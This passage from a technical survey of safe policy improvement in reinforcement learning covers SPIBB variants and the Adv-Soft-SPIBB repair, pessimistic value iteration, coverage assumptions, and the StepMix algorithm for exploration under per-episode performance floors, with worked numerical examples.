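The first theorem of Nadjahi and colleagues adds a second condition, that the policy's average advantage, as estimated from the data, must be at least zero in every state. An action's advantage is the extra return from taking it once and then following the baseline, compared with following the baseline from the start. A policy that meets both conditions has a value at most εV_max/(1 − γ) below the baseline's in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

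For the 25-cell grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. The uncertainty in this theorem after n visits is e = √( (2/n) ln(2|X||A|/δ) ), without the factor 2^|X|. If two actions have 10,000 visits each, the policy can move at most about 6% of the total probability from one to the other, or about 1% if one of them has only 100 visits. A complete switch requires about 2.7 million visits to each action, a twelfth of SPIBB's threshold.

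However, the algorithms that Nadjahi and colleagues recommend do not enforce the second condition. They improve the policy over many rounds, and they evaluate actions in each round using the latest policy's value instead of the baseline's. The condition holds if the algorithm stops after one round. For the full algorithms, a second theorem in the paper replaces the condition with an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. It assumes that, for any state-action pair, the average uncertainty over the pairs that the baseline could visit next is at most κ times the uncertainty of the current pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, this average can be at most about 5% higher than the current pair's uncertainty.

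### Why the proof fails

Scholl and colleagues found that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the records contain N visits to the starting state, each final state has N/n visits on average, and a state with N/n visits has √n times the uncertainty of the starting state. If the visits are unevenly spread, the average uncertainty of the final states is higher still. With two final states, this average is at least 1.41 times the uncertainty of the starting state, which is too high for any discount factor above 0.71. More data cannot help, because all the counts grow together.

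The baseline's choices can split the data in the same way as chance. Suppose that an action always leads to a state that the agent can reach no other way, and that the baseline picks evenly among four actions there. Each of the four then has about a quarter as many visits as the first action, and therefore about twice its uncertainty. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the random environments from Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, and for discount factors above 0.6 they found no baseline and data set for which it held.

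This result takes away the proof that Soft-SPIBB is safe, but does not show that it is unsafe. In the counterexample, the agent has only one action, so every policy is identical to the baseline and cannot be worse. The second theorem is still true wherever its assumption holds, but a user has little reason to expect that in a realistic environment.

Scholl and colleagues also found a smaller gap in the proof of the first theorem. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to action values computed from the estimated model, but these values are not averages of independent observations.

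### The repair

The corrected algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, enforces the missing condition in every round. For each state-action pair, it averages the returns that the baseline obtained after taking that action in that state. The new policy must stay within the error budget and, in every state, have at least as high an average by this measure as the baseline.

The proof uses an identity that splits the difference between two policies into single departures. For any starting state s,

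V^π(s) − V^{π_b}(s) = Σ_{s′} d(s′) Σ_a Q^{π_b}(s′, a) × [ π(a | s′) − π_b(a | s′) ],

where d(s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows the new policy. Now write each baseline value Q as the observed average plus an error. The part with the observed averages is never negative, because the algorithm enforces exactly this. The error budget limits the other part to εG_max per visit, where G_max bounds the size of a return. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) worse than the baseline in all states at once.

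This argument avoids the problem in the two-state example from the first section, where the agent could repeat a risky step because each repetition passed the same test. Adv-Soft-SPIBB permits a departure from the baseline only if the data show no loss relative to it. Repeated departures can therefore accumulate estimation errors, which the factor 1/(1 − γ) already covers, but not known losses.

The theorem requires the returns for each pair to be independent of one another. If an agent visits the same pair twice in one episode, the later return is part of the earlier one, so the two are not independent. Using only the first visit to a pair in each episode would solve this but would discard data.

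### What a million steps can guarantee

Scholl and colleagues measured how useful the bounds are on the Wet Chicken benchmark. A boat drifts towards a waterfall on a river of 25 squares, and the reward grows as the boat nears the edge. If the boat goes over, it starts again upstream. There are 5 actions and the discount factor is 0.95. A policy that acts at random has an expected return of 20.7, the best policy 43.1 and the baseline in this experiment 29.5.

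They asked for a guarantee that the new policy's return would be at least 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline's. For SPIBB, they calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair. That number corresponds to δ = 0.95, and the intended δ = 0.05 gives about 2.07 million. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged unless the records contained well over 10 million steps, so they left it out of the experiment.

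They ran Adv-Soft-SPIBB with two kinds of confidence interval, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one that uses the observed variance, like the bound of Thomas and colleagues in the previous section. The third algorithm, DUIPI, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the values. Its bound relies on approximations, such as treating the values as normally distributed and ignoring correlations between estimates. The table shows the average return of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, with the guaranteed return in brackets.

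| Algorithm | 10,000 recorded steps | 100,000 recorded steps | 1,000,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Soft-SPIBB (Hoeffding) | 29.7 (21.5) | 30.4 (21.5) | 32.1 (21.5) |
| Adv-Soft-SPIBB (variance) | 29.7 (21.5) | 30.9 (21.5) | 35.4 (21.5) |
| DUIPI | 29.7 (26.5) | 30.1 (29.5) | 38.0 (37.6) |

The bounds held in every run. But after a million steps in an environment with 25 states, the proven guarantee was still only slightly better than acting at random, even though the policies were better than the baseline. Asking for a stronger guarantee makes the algorithm more cautious. Halving the error budget raises the guaranteed return to 25.5, but lowers the return in the worst 1% at a million steps to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and 33.2 with the variance-based interval. Only DUIPI had a guarantee above the baseline, but its guarantee, unlike the others, relies on approximations.

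In a separate comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned each algorithm for performance alone. The best settings for Adv-Soft-SPIBB in Wet Chicken were ε = 1 and δ = 1. With these values, the theorem's bound allows a loss of 800, although returns range only from 0 to 80, and the bound can fail with probability 1. Even so, the algorithms that restrict the policy had the best results in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The strongest member of the SPIBB family was another heuristic without a proof, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the error budget.

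### An unknown baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it needs to know them. That is reasonable if the baseline is a computer program, but a hospital cannot write down the probability with which its doctors choose each treatment. It can estimate the probabilities from its records, but this weakens the method. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) found in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* that SPIBB's worst results in a grid environment got worse when it used an estimated baseline.

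Their own algorithm, Decision-Point RL, doesn't copy the baseline at all. It recommends an action only if the records contain at least N∧ examples of that action in that state and their average return is at least as high as the baseline's average there. In all other states, it defers to whoever was making the decisions before. The theorem needs no knowledge of the baseline's probabilities, but the old decision-maker has to remain available. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from the starting state is at most

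(V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (1/N∧) ln( C/δ ) ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ visits. States that the baseline seldom visits no longer weaken the bound. For the 25-cell grid, a loss of at most 0.1 needs about 304,000 visits per pair if all 100 pairs pass the threshold, and about 212,000 if only ten do. That is less than a hundredth of SPIBB's requirement, though still a great deal of data for a small grid.

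Sharma and colleagues also tested a version for continuous states on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With a threshold of 50 similar cases, the algorithm deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method in the comparison with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions, but the estimate came from the old records, and nobody used the policy to treat patients. A threshold of 50 is again too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, because with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 the permitted loss would be more than three times V_max.

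### Prediction errors instead of visit counts

Visit counts are uninformative when the state is an image, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, replace the counts with the average prediction error of a learned world model, a neural network that predicts rewards and next states in a compressed representation. They also let the agent keep interacting with the environment, so the "old policy" is the version before the latest update, and each update can use fresh data from that version.

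Since an average error can hide large errors in places that the old policy rarely visits, the new policy must stay close to the old one. Let D be the largest ratio π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s) over all states and actions. The theorem requires D to be below 1/γ. Over t steps, a sequence of actions can become at most D^t times as likely as before, while discounting multiplies the weight of what follows by γ^t. The bound on D makes the product (Dγ)^t shrink with time, so the total error stays finite. With γ = 0.95, an action that had a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most about 0.526 in one update.

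Under this restriction, the real improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus

ζ = L × ( E_R/γ + K × E_P ) × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ).

Here L is the average episode length under the old policy, E_R is the average error in predicted rewards, and E_P is the average error in predicted next states. The constant K limits how fast values can change between neighbouring states in the model. This theorem, like SPIBB's, concerns the return from the starting state. It contains no δ because it uses the true average errors. Delgrange and colleagues give a separate version with confidence bounds for errors estimated from data.

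The formula has no term for the number of states, but it requires a very accurate model. If γ = 0.95, D = 1.02 and episodes last 100 steps on average, keeping ζ at 0.1 requires an average reward error below 0.00002, even when the model predicts every next state perfectly. Each update also has its own ζ, so small permitted losses can add up over a long training run.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that removes the incentive to change action probabilities beyond a chosen range. DeepSPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage of each action to steer the policy away from situations that the model predicts badly. PPO discourages large changes but doesn't strictly prevent them, so DeepSPI may exceed the theorem's limit on policy changes. The usual ranges are also too wide for the theorem. A range of 10% corresponds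 to D = 1.1, but with γ = 0.99 the theorem requires D below about 1.01.

Delgrange and colleagues first tested DeepSPI in a small maze with two corridors. Moving up brings a large reward at the end of one corridor and a much larger penalty at the end of the other. PPO's internal representation merged the two end cells, so its best option was to avoid moving up in both, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI kept the cells separate and reached a return of about 8.

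They then compared the algorithms on 57 Atari games. To make the games less predictable, they repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.3 and began episodes with up to 60 idle frames. DeepSPI scored better overall than PPO and a version of PPO that trains the same world model without limiting its effect on the policy. It also predicted next states more accurately. These scores measure average performance, not how often an update made the policy worse.

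The theorem applies most directly to a policy trained inside the world model. Delgrange and colleagues built DreamSPI to do this, training the policy only on imagined episodes. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other algorithms.

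## Pessimistic value iteration from fixed data

The SPIBB algorithms limit which of the old policy's choices may change. Another approach lets the policy change anywhere, but lowers each action's estimated value by a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Jin and colleagues analysed a plain version called pessimistic value iteration. It has no fallback policy and can be run without knowing how the old policy chose its actions, so their analysis shows what pessimism alone can guarantee.

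Episodes last H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues assume only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the real environment. Whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even in response to earlier results, and may never have tried some actions.

### The backward recursion

The algorithm starts at the end of the episode and works backwards. Nothing remains to be earned after the last step, so it sets V̂_{H+1} = 0. Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1, it does the following for every state s and action a:

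1. It averages r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) over the recorded visits to (s, a) at step h, where r is the reward and s′ the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a).
3. It clips the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the least and the most that an agent can earn from step h onwards. This gives Q̂_h(s, a).

In each state, the learned policy takes the action with the highest Q̂_h, and that highest value becomes V̂_h(s).

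The only requirement on the penalties is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recorded average in the first step of the recursion is within Γ_h(s, a) of the true average for all states, actions and time steps at once. The event that all these bounds hold is the confidence event for the whole method.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because V̂_{h+1} may depend on the same records, while Hoeffding's inequality needs a quantity chosen in advance. Jin and colleagues give two remedies. One is to make the penalty large enough for every value function that the algorithm could produce. The other is to split the episodes into H batches and use a separate batch for each step. In a small environment with separate batches, a valid penalty is

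Γ_h(s, a) = (H − h + 1) × √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ),

where M is the number of combinations of state, action and step, and n is the number of visits to (s, a) in the batch for step h. If there are no visits, the penalty is the whole range, H − h + 1.

### Two guarantees

Let G_h(s, a) be the true average of r + V̂_{h+1}(s′). On the confidence event,

G_h(s, a) − 2Γ_h(s, a) ≤ Q̂_h(s, a) ≤ G_h(s, a).

The recorded average is within Γ of G, so subtracting the penalty Γ gives a value between G − 2Γ and G. Clipping preserves both bounds because G lies between 0 and H − h + 1.

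The first guarantee is that V̂_h(s) is at most the learned policy's true value, in every state and at every step. Jiang and Xie (2025) prove this by induction in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. After the last step, both values are zero. Suppose that V̂_{h+1} is at most the learned policy's true value in every state. Then G_h(s, a) is at most the true return from taking a and following the learned policy afterwards, because the two differ only in the value they assign to the next state. Since Q̂_h is at most G_h, it is also at most this true return. Setting a to the learned policy's action gives the result for step h.

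The bound also accounts for repeated risks like the gamble in the two-state example, because V̂_{h+1} estimates the return from continuing to follow the learned policy. It bounds the average return, so the return in a particular episode can still be lower.

The second guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy π. The algorithm picks the action with the highest Q̂_h, so V̂_h(s) is at least Q̂_h(s, π(s)), which is at least G_h(s, π(s)) − 2Γ_h(s, π(s)). The true value of π in s consists of the same average reward plus the true value of π in the next state. Subtracting gives

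V^π_h(s) − V̂_h(s) ≤ 2Γ_h(s, π(s)) + E[ V^π_{h+1}(s′) − V̂_{h+1}(s′) ].

The last term is the same difference one step later, so we can apply the inequality again until the episode ends. By the first guarantee, replacing V̂ with the learned policy's true value can only shrink the difference. Therefore, from every starting state s,

V^π_1(s) − V^learned_1(s) ≤ 2 × E_π[ Γ_1 + Γ_2 + … + Γ_H ],

where the average is over the path that π takes from s. With the optimal policy as π, this is the theorem of Jin and colleagues. One Γ covers the possibility that the data made π look worse than it is, and the other is the deliberate penalty.

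The bound does not include the penalties along the learned policy's own path. Jin and colleagues show that for an algorithm without pessimism, the gap also includes the estimation errors along that path, so spurious correlation can make the gap large.

### Three actions with unequal records

Suppose there is one state, one step and three actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1. With δ = 0.05, the margin for n samples is √(ln(120) / (2n)).

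| Action | Samples | Observed average | Margin | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.551 | 0.60 |
| B | 50 | 0.70 | 0.219 | 0.481 | 0.70 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 1.094 | 0 | 0.30 |

An algorithm that picks the action with the highest sample average picks C, the worst action, because both samples of C succeeded, which happens in 9% of data sets. The pessimistic algorithm picks A.

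Pessimism leads the algorithm to choose A here, although B is better. The resulting loss is 0.1, which is within the theorem's bound of twice B's margin, or 0.438. If B's average stayed at 0.70, the algorithm would switch to B after 108 samples.

### Coverage of one policy or of all

The usual measure of coverage for a policy π is C_π, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. For the policy that always takes A, C_π is 1,052/1,000, or about 1.05. For B it is 21, and for C it is 526. In the bounds that Jiang and Xie derive, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C_π.

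All-policy coverage means that C_π is bounded for every policy the algorithm might choose. Algorithms without pessimism need this because a badly covered policy may look best by luck. Pessimistic algorithms need only single-policy coverage, which bounds C_π for the comparison policy alone. The two requirements can differ enormously, as in a tree-shaped environment that Jiang and Xie consider, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, so in any data set at least one path gets no more than a millionth of the episodes, and the all-policy ratio is at least a million. If the data contain mostly one good path, the ratio for that path is close to 1.

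State-based coverage is also much easier to achieve than the coverage that importance sampling requires. Suppose the environment has one state and two actions, and the old policy chooses between them with equal probability. A policy that always takes the first action has C_π = 2 for any episode length, but its importance weights reach 2^20, or about a million, after 20 steps.

### How much data any algorithm needs

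Even with good coverage, penalties can be large over long episodes. For example, in a problem with 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with δ = 0.05, if every pair on the optimal path has 10,000 visits in its batch, the penalties on that path add up to about 5. The theorem's bound on the loss is then about 10, out of a maximum return of 20. Reducing this bound to 1 requires about a million visits per pair.

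Some of this comes from the Hoeffding-style penalty. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace it with a penalty based on the observed variance,

Γ = 2√( variance × L / n ) + 14HL / n, with L = ln(number of combinations / δ).

In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so only the second term remains. With 10,000 visits per pair, the permitted loss in the example would be about 12, slightly worse than before because of the large constant. With a million visits per pair, it would be 0.12 instead of 1.

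No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Jin and colleagues prove this with an environment in which only the first action matters. It leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward, and two of the actions have different, unknown chances of reaching the rewarding state. If these chances differ by about 1/√n, n samples of each action are not enough to tell reliably which is better, and a wrong choice reduces the expected reward by that difference at every remaining step. For small environments, Yin and Wang give a worst-case requirement of order H³SC/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, C the coverage ratio of the optimal policy and ε the permitted loss. Their algorithm matches this requirement up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 steps, 25 states, C = 2 and ε = 1, the formula gives 400,000 episodes.

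Yin and Wang also prove a stronger kind of lower bound, which applies to each individual environment. They call their algorithm nearly optimal in this sense too, but the two bounds differ by a factor of √(H/d), where d is the probability of the rarest recorded pair. For H = 20 steps and d = 0.01, that factor is about 45.

### Where data are missing

A lower bound can be valid but useless. An algorithm that reported a value of zero for every state would satisfy the first guarantee without using any data. Pessimistic value iteration does much the same where it has no data, because the penalty there is as large as the range of possible returns.

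More episodes from the same source do not help. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who only ever uses one treatment. We cannot learn from this doctor's records whether another treatment works better, however many patients they cover. To measure the resulting loss, they imagine an environment in which every unrecorded action leads to a state that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. Suppose the optimal policy has a 10% chance of taking an unrecorded action at step 5 of 20 and otherwise stays within the data. It then loses 16 steps of reward with probability 0.1, which adds as much as 1.6 to the bound on the loss, however many episodes are collected. Steier makes the general point that when the coverage ratio is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

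The lack of a fallback policy matters most in states with no records. Every action there has an estimated value of zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them and may pick a disastrous one, even if the old policy would have chosen a safe one. The lower bound is still correct, because no value is below zero, but it offers no protection. SPIBB would copy the old policy's action probabilities in such a state.

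### What a fallback policy adds

If one fixed policy collected all the data, its coverage ratio is 1. Using it as the comparison policy in the second guarantee therefore gives a bound that shrinks as the dataset grows, even if the optimal policy visits states or takes actions that are absent from the data.

Pessimism alone can replace a policy with a worse one, within a known margin. In the three-action example, suppose the old policy takes A, B and C in the proportions 1,000 to 50 to 2. Its average penalty is 0.059, so the pessimistic choice can be at most 0.118 worse than the old policy. That choice, always taking A, earns 0.600, while the old policy earns 0.604 because it sometimes takes B.

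One way to prevent this is to be pessimistic about the difference in return between the new policy and the old one, instead of the new policy's return. Jiang and Xie describe a method that considers every model compatible with the data and maximises the improvement under the least favourable model. The old policy's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero. The chosen policy therefore cannot be worse than the old one as long as the real environment is among the models.

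In the worst case for switching to A, A earns 0.551, B earns 0.919 and C earns 1, so the switch would lose 0.018. Every other change could also lose reward, because the three confidence intervals overlap, so this method keeps the old policy. It would start moving probability from A to B only after 918 samples of B averaging 0.70, compared with 108 for ordinary pessimism.

A user can also use the lower bound to decide whether to deploy a new policy. A user who requires an average reward of at least 0.5 can deploy A, whose lower bound is 0.551, but one who requires 0.6 keeps the old policy. Unlike the test of Thomas and colleagues, this check needs no held-out data, but its margin is wider.

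### Large state spaces

When most states appear at most once in the data, the learner has to choose its value estimates from a restricted class of functions, such as weighted sums of known features. Its guarantee then depends on assumptions about that class.

Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true value function, is enough for ordinary prediction given sufficient data, but not for reinforcement learning. This is because each round of estimation uses the previous round's estimates as its targets. Suppose two states have no rewards and both lead to the second state. The learner represents their values as θ and 2θ, which is correct when θ = 0. In each round, it fits both values to the target 2γθ, using the old θ. If the data contain both states equally often, least squares gives a new θ equal to 1.2γ times the old one. With γ = 0.99, any initial error grows by 19% per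 round and is about 5,500 times as large after 50 rounds, even with unlimited data.

Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that the exact targets computed from any function in the class also lie in the class. The example violates this requirement because the targets are equal in both states, while the class requires one value to be twice the other. Enlarging the class may not fix the problem. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that each added function has its own targets, which may lie outside the class.

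Pessimistic value iteration needs still more, since subtracting a penalty can take an estimate out of the class. Jiang and Xie note that analyses therefore often assume that the targets computed from every function, inside the class or not, belong to the class. For weighted sums of features, this is equivalent to a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features. Jin and colleagues prove their main concrete result for this case. Their penalty is

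Γ_h(s, a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where φ is the list of features of (s, a), Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs at step h, and β grows with the number of features and the horizon. The penalty depends on how much data there is in the direction of φ. For example, if the records contain 1,000 actions with features (1, 0) and 1,000 with features (0, 1), an action with features (0.6, 0.8) has the same penalty as the recorded ones, although nobody has ever tried it.

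This greatly reduces the data needed if the features are right, but with the wrong features the algorithm understates the uncertainty about an untested action. Steier warns that pessimism cannot protect against this systematic error and that more data cannot repair it. Steier also notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. As a partial test, Steier suggests fitting the values on some of the data and checking whether the prediction errors on the rest grow with the horizon.

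The theorem does not cover neural networks, because it requires an error bar at every state and action. Linear regression and Gaussian-process models can supply these error bars under their own assumptions. Jiang and Xie describe a common substitute, treating the last layer of a network as the features, but this breaks the guarantee. Another common method penalises the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old policies' action probabilities. Jiang and Xie consider this penalty very weak, since even a thousandfold increase in an action's probability gives a logarithm of only 6.9.

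Some pessimistic methods need weaker assumptions. One of them keeps all the value functions that fit the data reasonably well and scores each policy by the lowest average value that any of them gives it over the starting states. Jiang and Xie show that this method needs completeness only for the comparison policy, as long as the class contains the true value function of every candidate policy. However, its lower bound covers only the average value over starting states, while pessimistic value iteration gives a lower bound for every state.

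Che lists which combinations of assumptions allow an algorithm to learn a near-optimal policy from an amount of data polynomial in the number of features, the number of actions, the horizon and the required accuracy. The table shows some of these combinations.

| Assumption about the values | Coverage | Form of the records | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class contains every policy's values | All policies | Unrestricted | No |
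| Class contains every policy's values | All policies | Whole episodes | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | All policies | Unrestricted | Yes |
| Linear MDP | One policy | Whole episodes | Yes |
| Class contains one policy's values | One policy | Whole episodes | No |
| Bellman completeness, class contains the optimal values | None assumed | Unrestricted | No |

A "no" means that for some environments and data sets that satisfy the assumptions, every algorithm, pessimistic or not, fails unless it has an impractically large amount of data. The first two rows differ only in the form of the records. In the unrestricted case, the data may consist of separate transitions from states that no single policy would have visited in that order, and the hard examples rely on such data. The fifth row is the most discouraging for a user who hopes to rely on a single good policy in the records, because whole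 episodes that cover this policy and the ability to represent its values are not enough.

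## Keeping every learning episode above a performance floor

The methods so far learn from fixed records. An agent that learns while acting must also try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know, and it must try them in the real environment. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents StepMix, an algorithm that explores while keeping the expected return of every episode above a floor.

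Each episode lasts H steps and begins in the same state, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It also has a baseline policy whose expected return V^b is above the floor γ. The difference κ = V^b − γ is the slack, and the agent doesn't need to know it. If π_k is the policy that the agent runs in episode k, the requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

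V^{π_k} ≥ γ for every episode k = 1, …, K.

Subject to this constraint, the agent tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the total expected reward it loses over the K episodes by not following the optimal policy from the start.

Most earlier work on this problem set a floor on the cumulative return instead, which lets an agent offset poor episodes with surplus reward from earlier ones. Suppose the baseline earns 1.6 per episode and the floor is 1.5 per episode. After 100 baseline episodes, the agent is 10 units above the cumulative floor, so it can run six episodes that earn nothing and still satisfy the cumulative constraint, while an episode-wise constraint would forbid all six.

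### How StepMix chooses a policy

Before each episode, StepMix estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far and computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the value of each action. In each state, the optimistic policy takes the action with the highest upper bound. Actions with few trials have high upper bounds because their confidence intervals are wide, so this policy explores.

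StepMix then builds H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy. The order matters for the proof because an optimal policy that takes over from the baseline partway through an episode does at least as well as the baseline would have done from there. If the optimal policy went first, it might lead to states where the baseline performs badly.

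StepMix computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's expected return. The table gives an invented example with three steps and a floor of 1.5.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | baseline | baseline | baseline | 1.7 |
| 2 | baseline | baseline | optimistic | 1.6 |
| 1 | baseline | optimistic | optimistic | 1.3 |
| 0 | optimistic | optimistic | optimistic | 0.9 |

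If candidate 0 passes, the agent runs it. If no candidate passes, the agent runs the baseline, which is safe by assumption. Otherwise, StepMix takes the passing candidate with the fewest baseline steps, here candidate 2, and mixes it with the next, more adventurous one. Candidate 1 gets the weight

ρ = (1.6 − 1.5) / (1.6 − 1.3) = 1/3.

The two candidates differ only at step 2, so the agent randomizes only there. It follows the baseline at step 1. At step 2, it follows the baseline with probability 2/3 and the optimistic policy with probability 1/3. At step 3, it follows the optimistic policy. The lower bound of the mixture is 2/3 × 1.6 + 1/3 × 1.3 = 1.5, which equals the floor.

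This calculation works when the two policies differ at a single step, because the mixture's return is then the weighted average of their returns. It can fail when they differ at more than one step. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and earns 1 only if both choices match. Always going left earns 1, and so does always going right, but choosing between these two policies with equal probability at each step earns 0.5 on average.

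The safety proof relies on the lower bounds holding for all candidates in all episodes on the confidence event. The true return of a mixture is then at least the weighted average of the lower bounds, which is γ. The fully optimistic policy runs only when its lower bound is at least γ, so its return is also at least γ.

Li and colleagues also analyse a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, which randomly picks either the baseline or the fully optimistic policy for the whole episode. In the example, EpsMix would pick the optimistic policy with probability (1.7 − 1.5)/(1.7 − 0.9), or 25%. It has the same guarantee as StepMix, but the floor holds only on average over the random pick, so in a quarter of episodes the agent follows a policy whose expected return might be as low as 0.9. StepMix has a milder version of the same weakness. Since its two candidates differ at one step, mixing them is equivalent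 to picking one before the episode, and in a third of episodes the agent follows candidate 1, whose expected return might be 1.3.

### The price of slack

With S states and A actions, the regret of StepMix is at most of the order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀ × (1/κ² + S/κ),

up to logarithmic factors, where Δ₀ is the difference in return between the optimal policy and the baseline. The first term is the best possible rate even for an agent with no safety constraint. The constraint adds only the last term, which grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes.

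The last term comes from counting the episodes in which the agent does not run the fully optimistic policy. In each of them, the lower bound of the chosen policy is at most γ, which is at least κ below the baseline's true return. So the agent's uncertainty must still be at least κ. But every episode adds data, and the total uncertainty over n such episodes grows only like √n, plus a part proportional to S. Leaving out the other factors, this gives

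nκ ≤ √n + S,

so n is at most of the order 1/κ² + S/κ. Each of these episodes costs about Δ₀ in lost reward.

If κ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the first part grows a hundredfold and the second tenfold. The combined effect depends on the number of states.

| States | 1/κ² + S/κ at κ = 0.1 | 1/κ² + S/κ at κ = 0.01 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 10,500 | 70 times |
| 25 | 350 | 12,500 | 36 times |
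| 1,000 | 10,100 | 110,000 | 11 times |

These figures ignore the constants in the proof, which are enormous. The full bound on the number of episodes is

(4608e²⁶/κ² + 2688e¹³S/κ) × H³SA × ln²(K + 1).

For 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps and κ = 0.1, this is about 6 × 10¹⁹ before the logarithmic factor. With these constants the first part dominates, so reducing κ to 0.01 multiplies the bound by almost exactly 100. The regret bound therefore has no practical use for a problem of this size, although it shows how regret scales. The safety guarantee does not depend on this count and holds from the first episode.

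To explore, the agent needs slack between the baseline's value and the floor. Suppose the agent knows that the baseline earns 1.6 and has never tried some other action at the first step, so its lower bound for that action is zero. With a floor of 1.5, StepMix can take the action with probability 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. With a floor of 1.59 the probability is 0.6%, and with a floor of 1.6 it is zero. If the baseline never takes the action either, an agent without slack will never learn what the action does.

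Li and colleagues say their added term matches, up to a constant, a lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved for the cumulative constraint. But that lower bound contains 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) where the added term has 1/κ² + S/κ, so the two differ considerably when κ is much smaller than Δ₀. With Δ₀ = 0.5, 1/κ² alone is 6 times as large as 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) at κ = 0.1 and 51 times as large at κ = 0.01.

### Experiments and a baseline learned from data

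Li and colleagues tested StepMix and EpsMix in a randomly generated environment with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps. The baseline preferred actions with high optimal values but gave every action some probability. In ten trials per setting, both algorithms converged to the optimal policy without violating the constraint, while an algorithm without the constraint fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor made both algorithms keep using the baseline longer. EpsMix converged slightly faster than StepMix.

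This is a mild test. Ten trials of one setting without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. The baseline also tries each action some of the time, so the agent can learn about all of them while following the baseline. The test therefore avoids the case where slack matters most.

As with SPIBB, the agent may know the baseline only through its records. For this case, Li and colleagues first apply pessimistic value iteration, the subject of the previous section, to the records and then use the resulting policy as the baseline. If the policy that produced the records has slack κ_μ, a sufficient number of recorded episodes is

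n = 16c² × ln²(2HSA/δ) × H⁵SA / κ_μ²,

where c is an unspecified constant. The learned baseline then keeps at least half of the slack with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and the other δ/2 covers the learning that follows. In the experiment, the floor was 2.2 and the data sets contained 5,000 and 8,000 episodes. No policy can earn more than 3 here, so the slack is at most 0.8. Even with that slack, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 9.7 million episodes. The smaller data sets nevertheless worked about as well as a given baseline, and more data gave a better start.

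### Zero violation and bounded violation

The floor in StepMix applies to the same reward that the agent maximises, but many safety problems have a separate cost with a budget. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, with a budget τ on the expected cost of each episode. They distinguish between an agent that knows a strictly safe policy, with expected cost c⁰ below τ, and one that knows only that such a policy exists.

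The first agent can avoid all violations with probability at least 1 − δ. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a penalty to the estimated cost of every state-action pair, which makes the cost estimates pessimistic. The agent runs the safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

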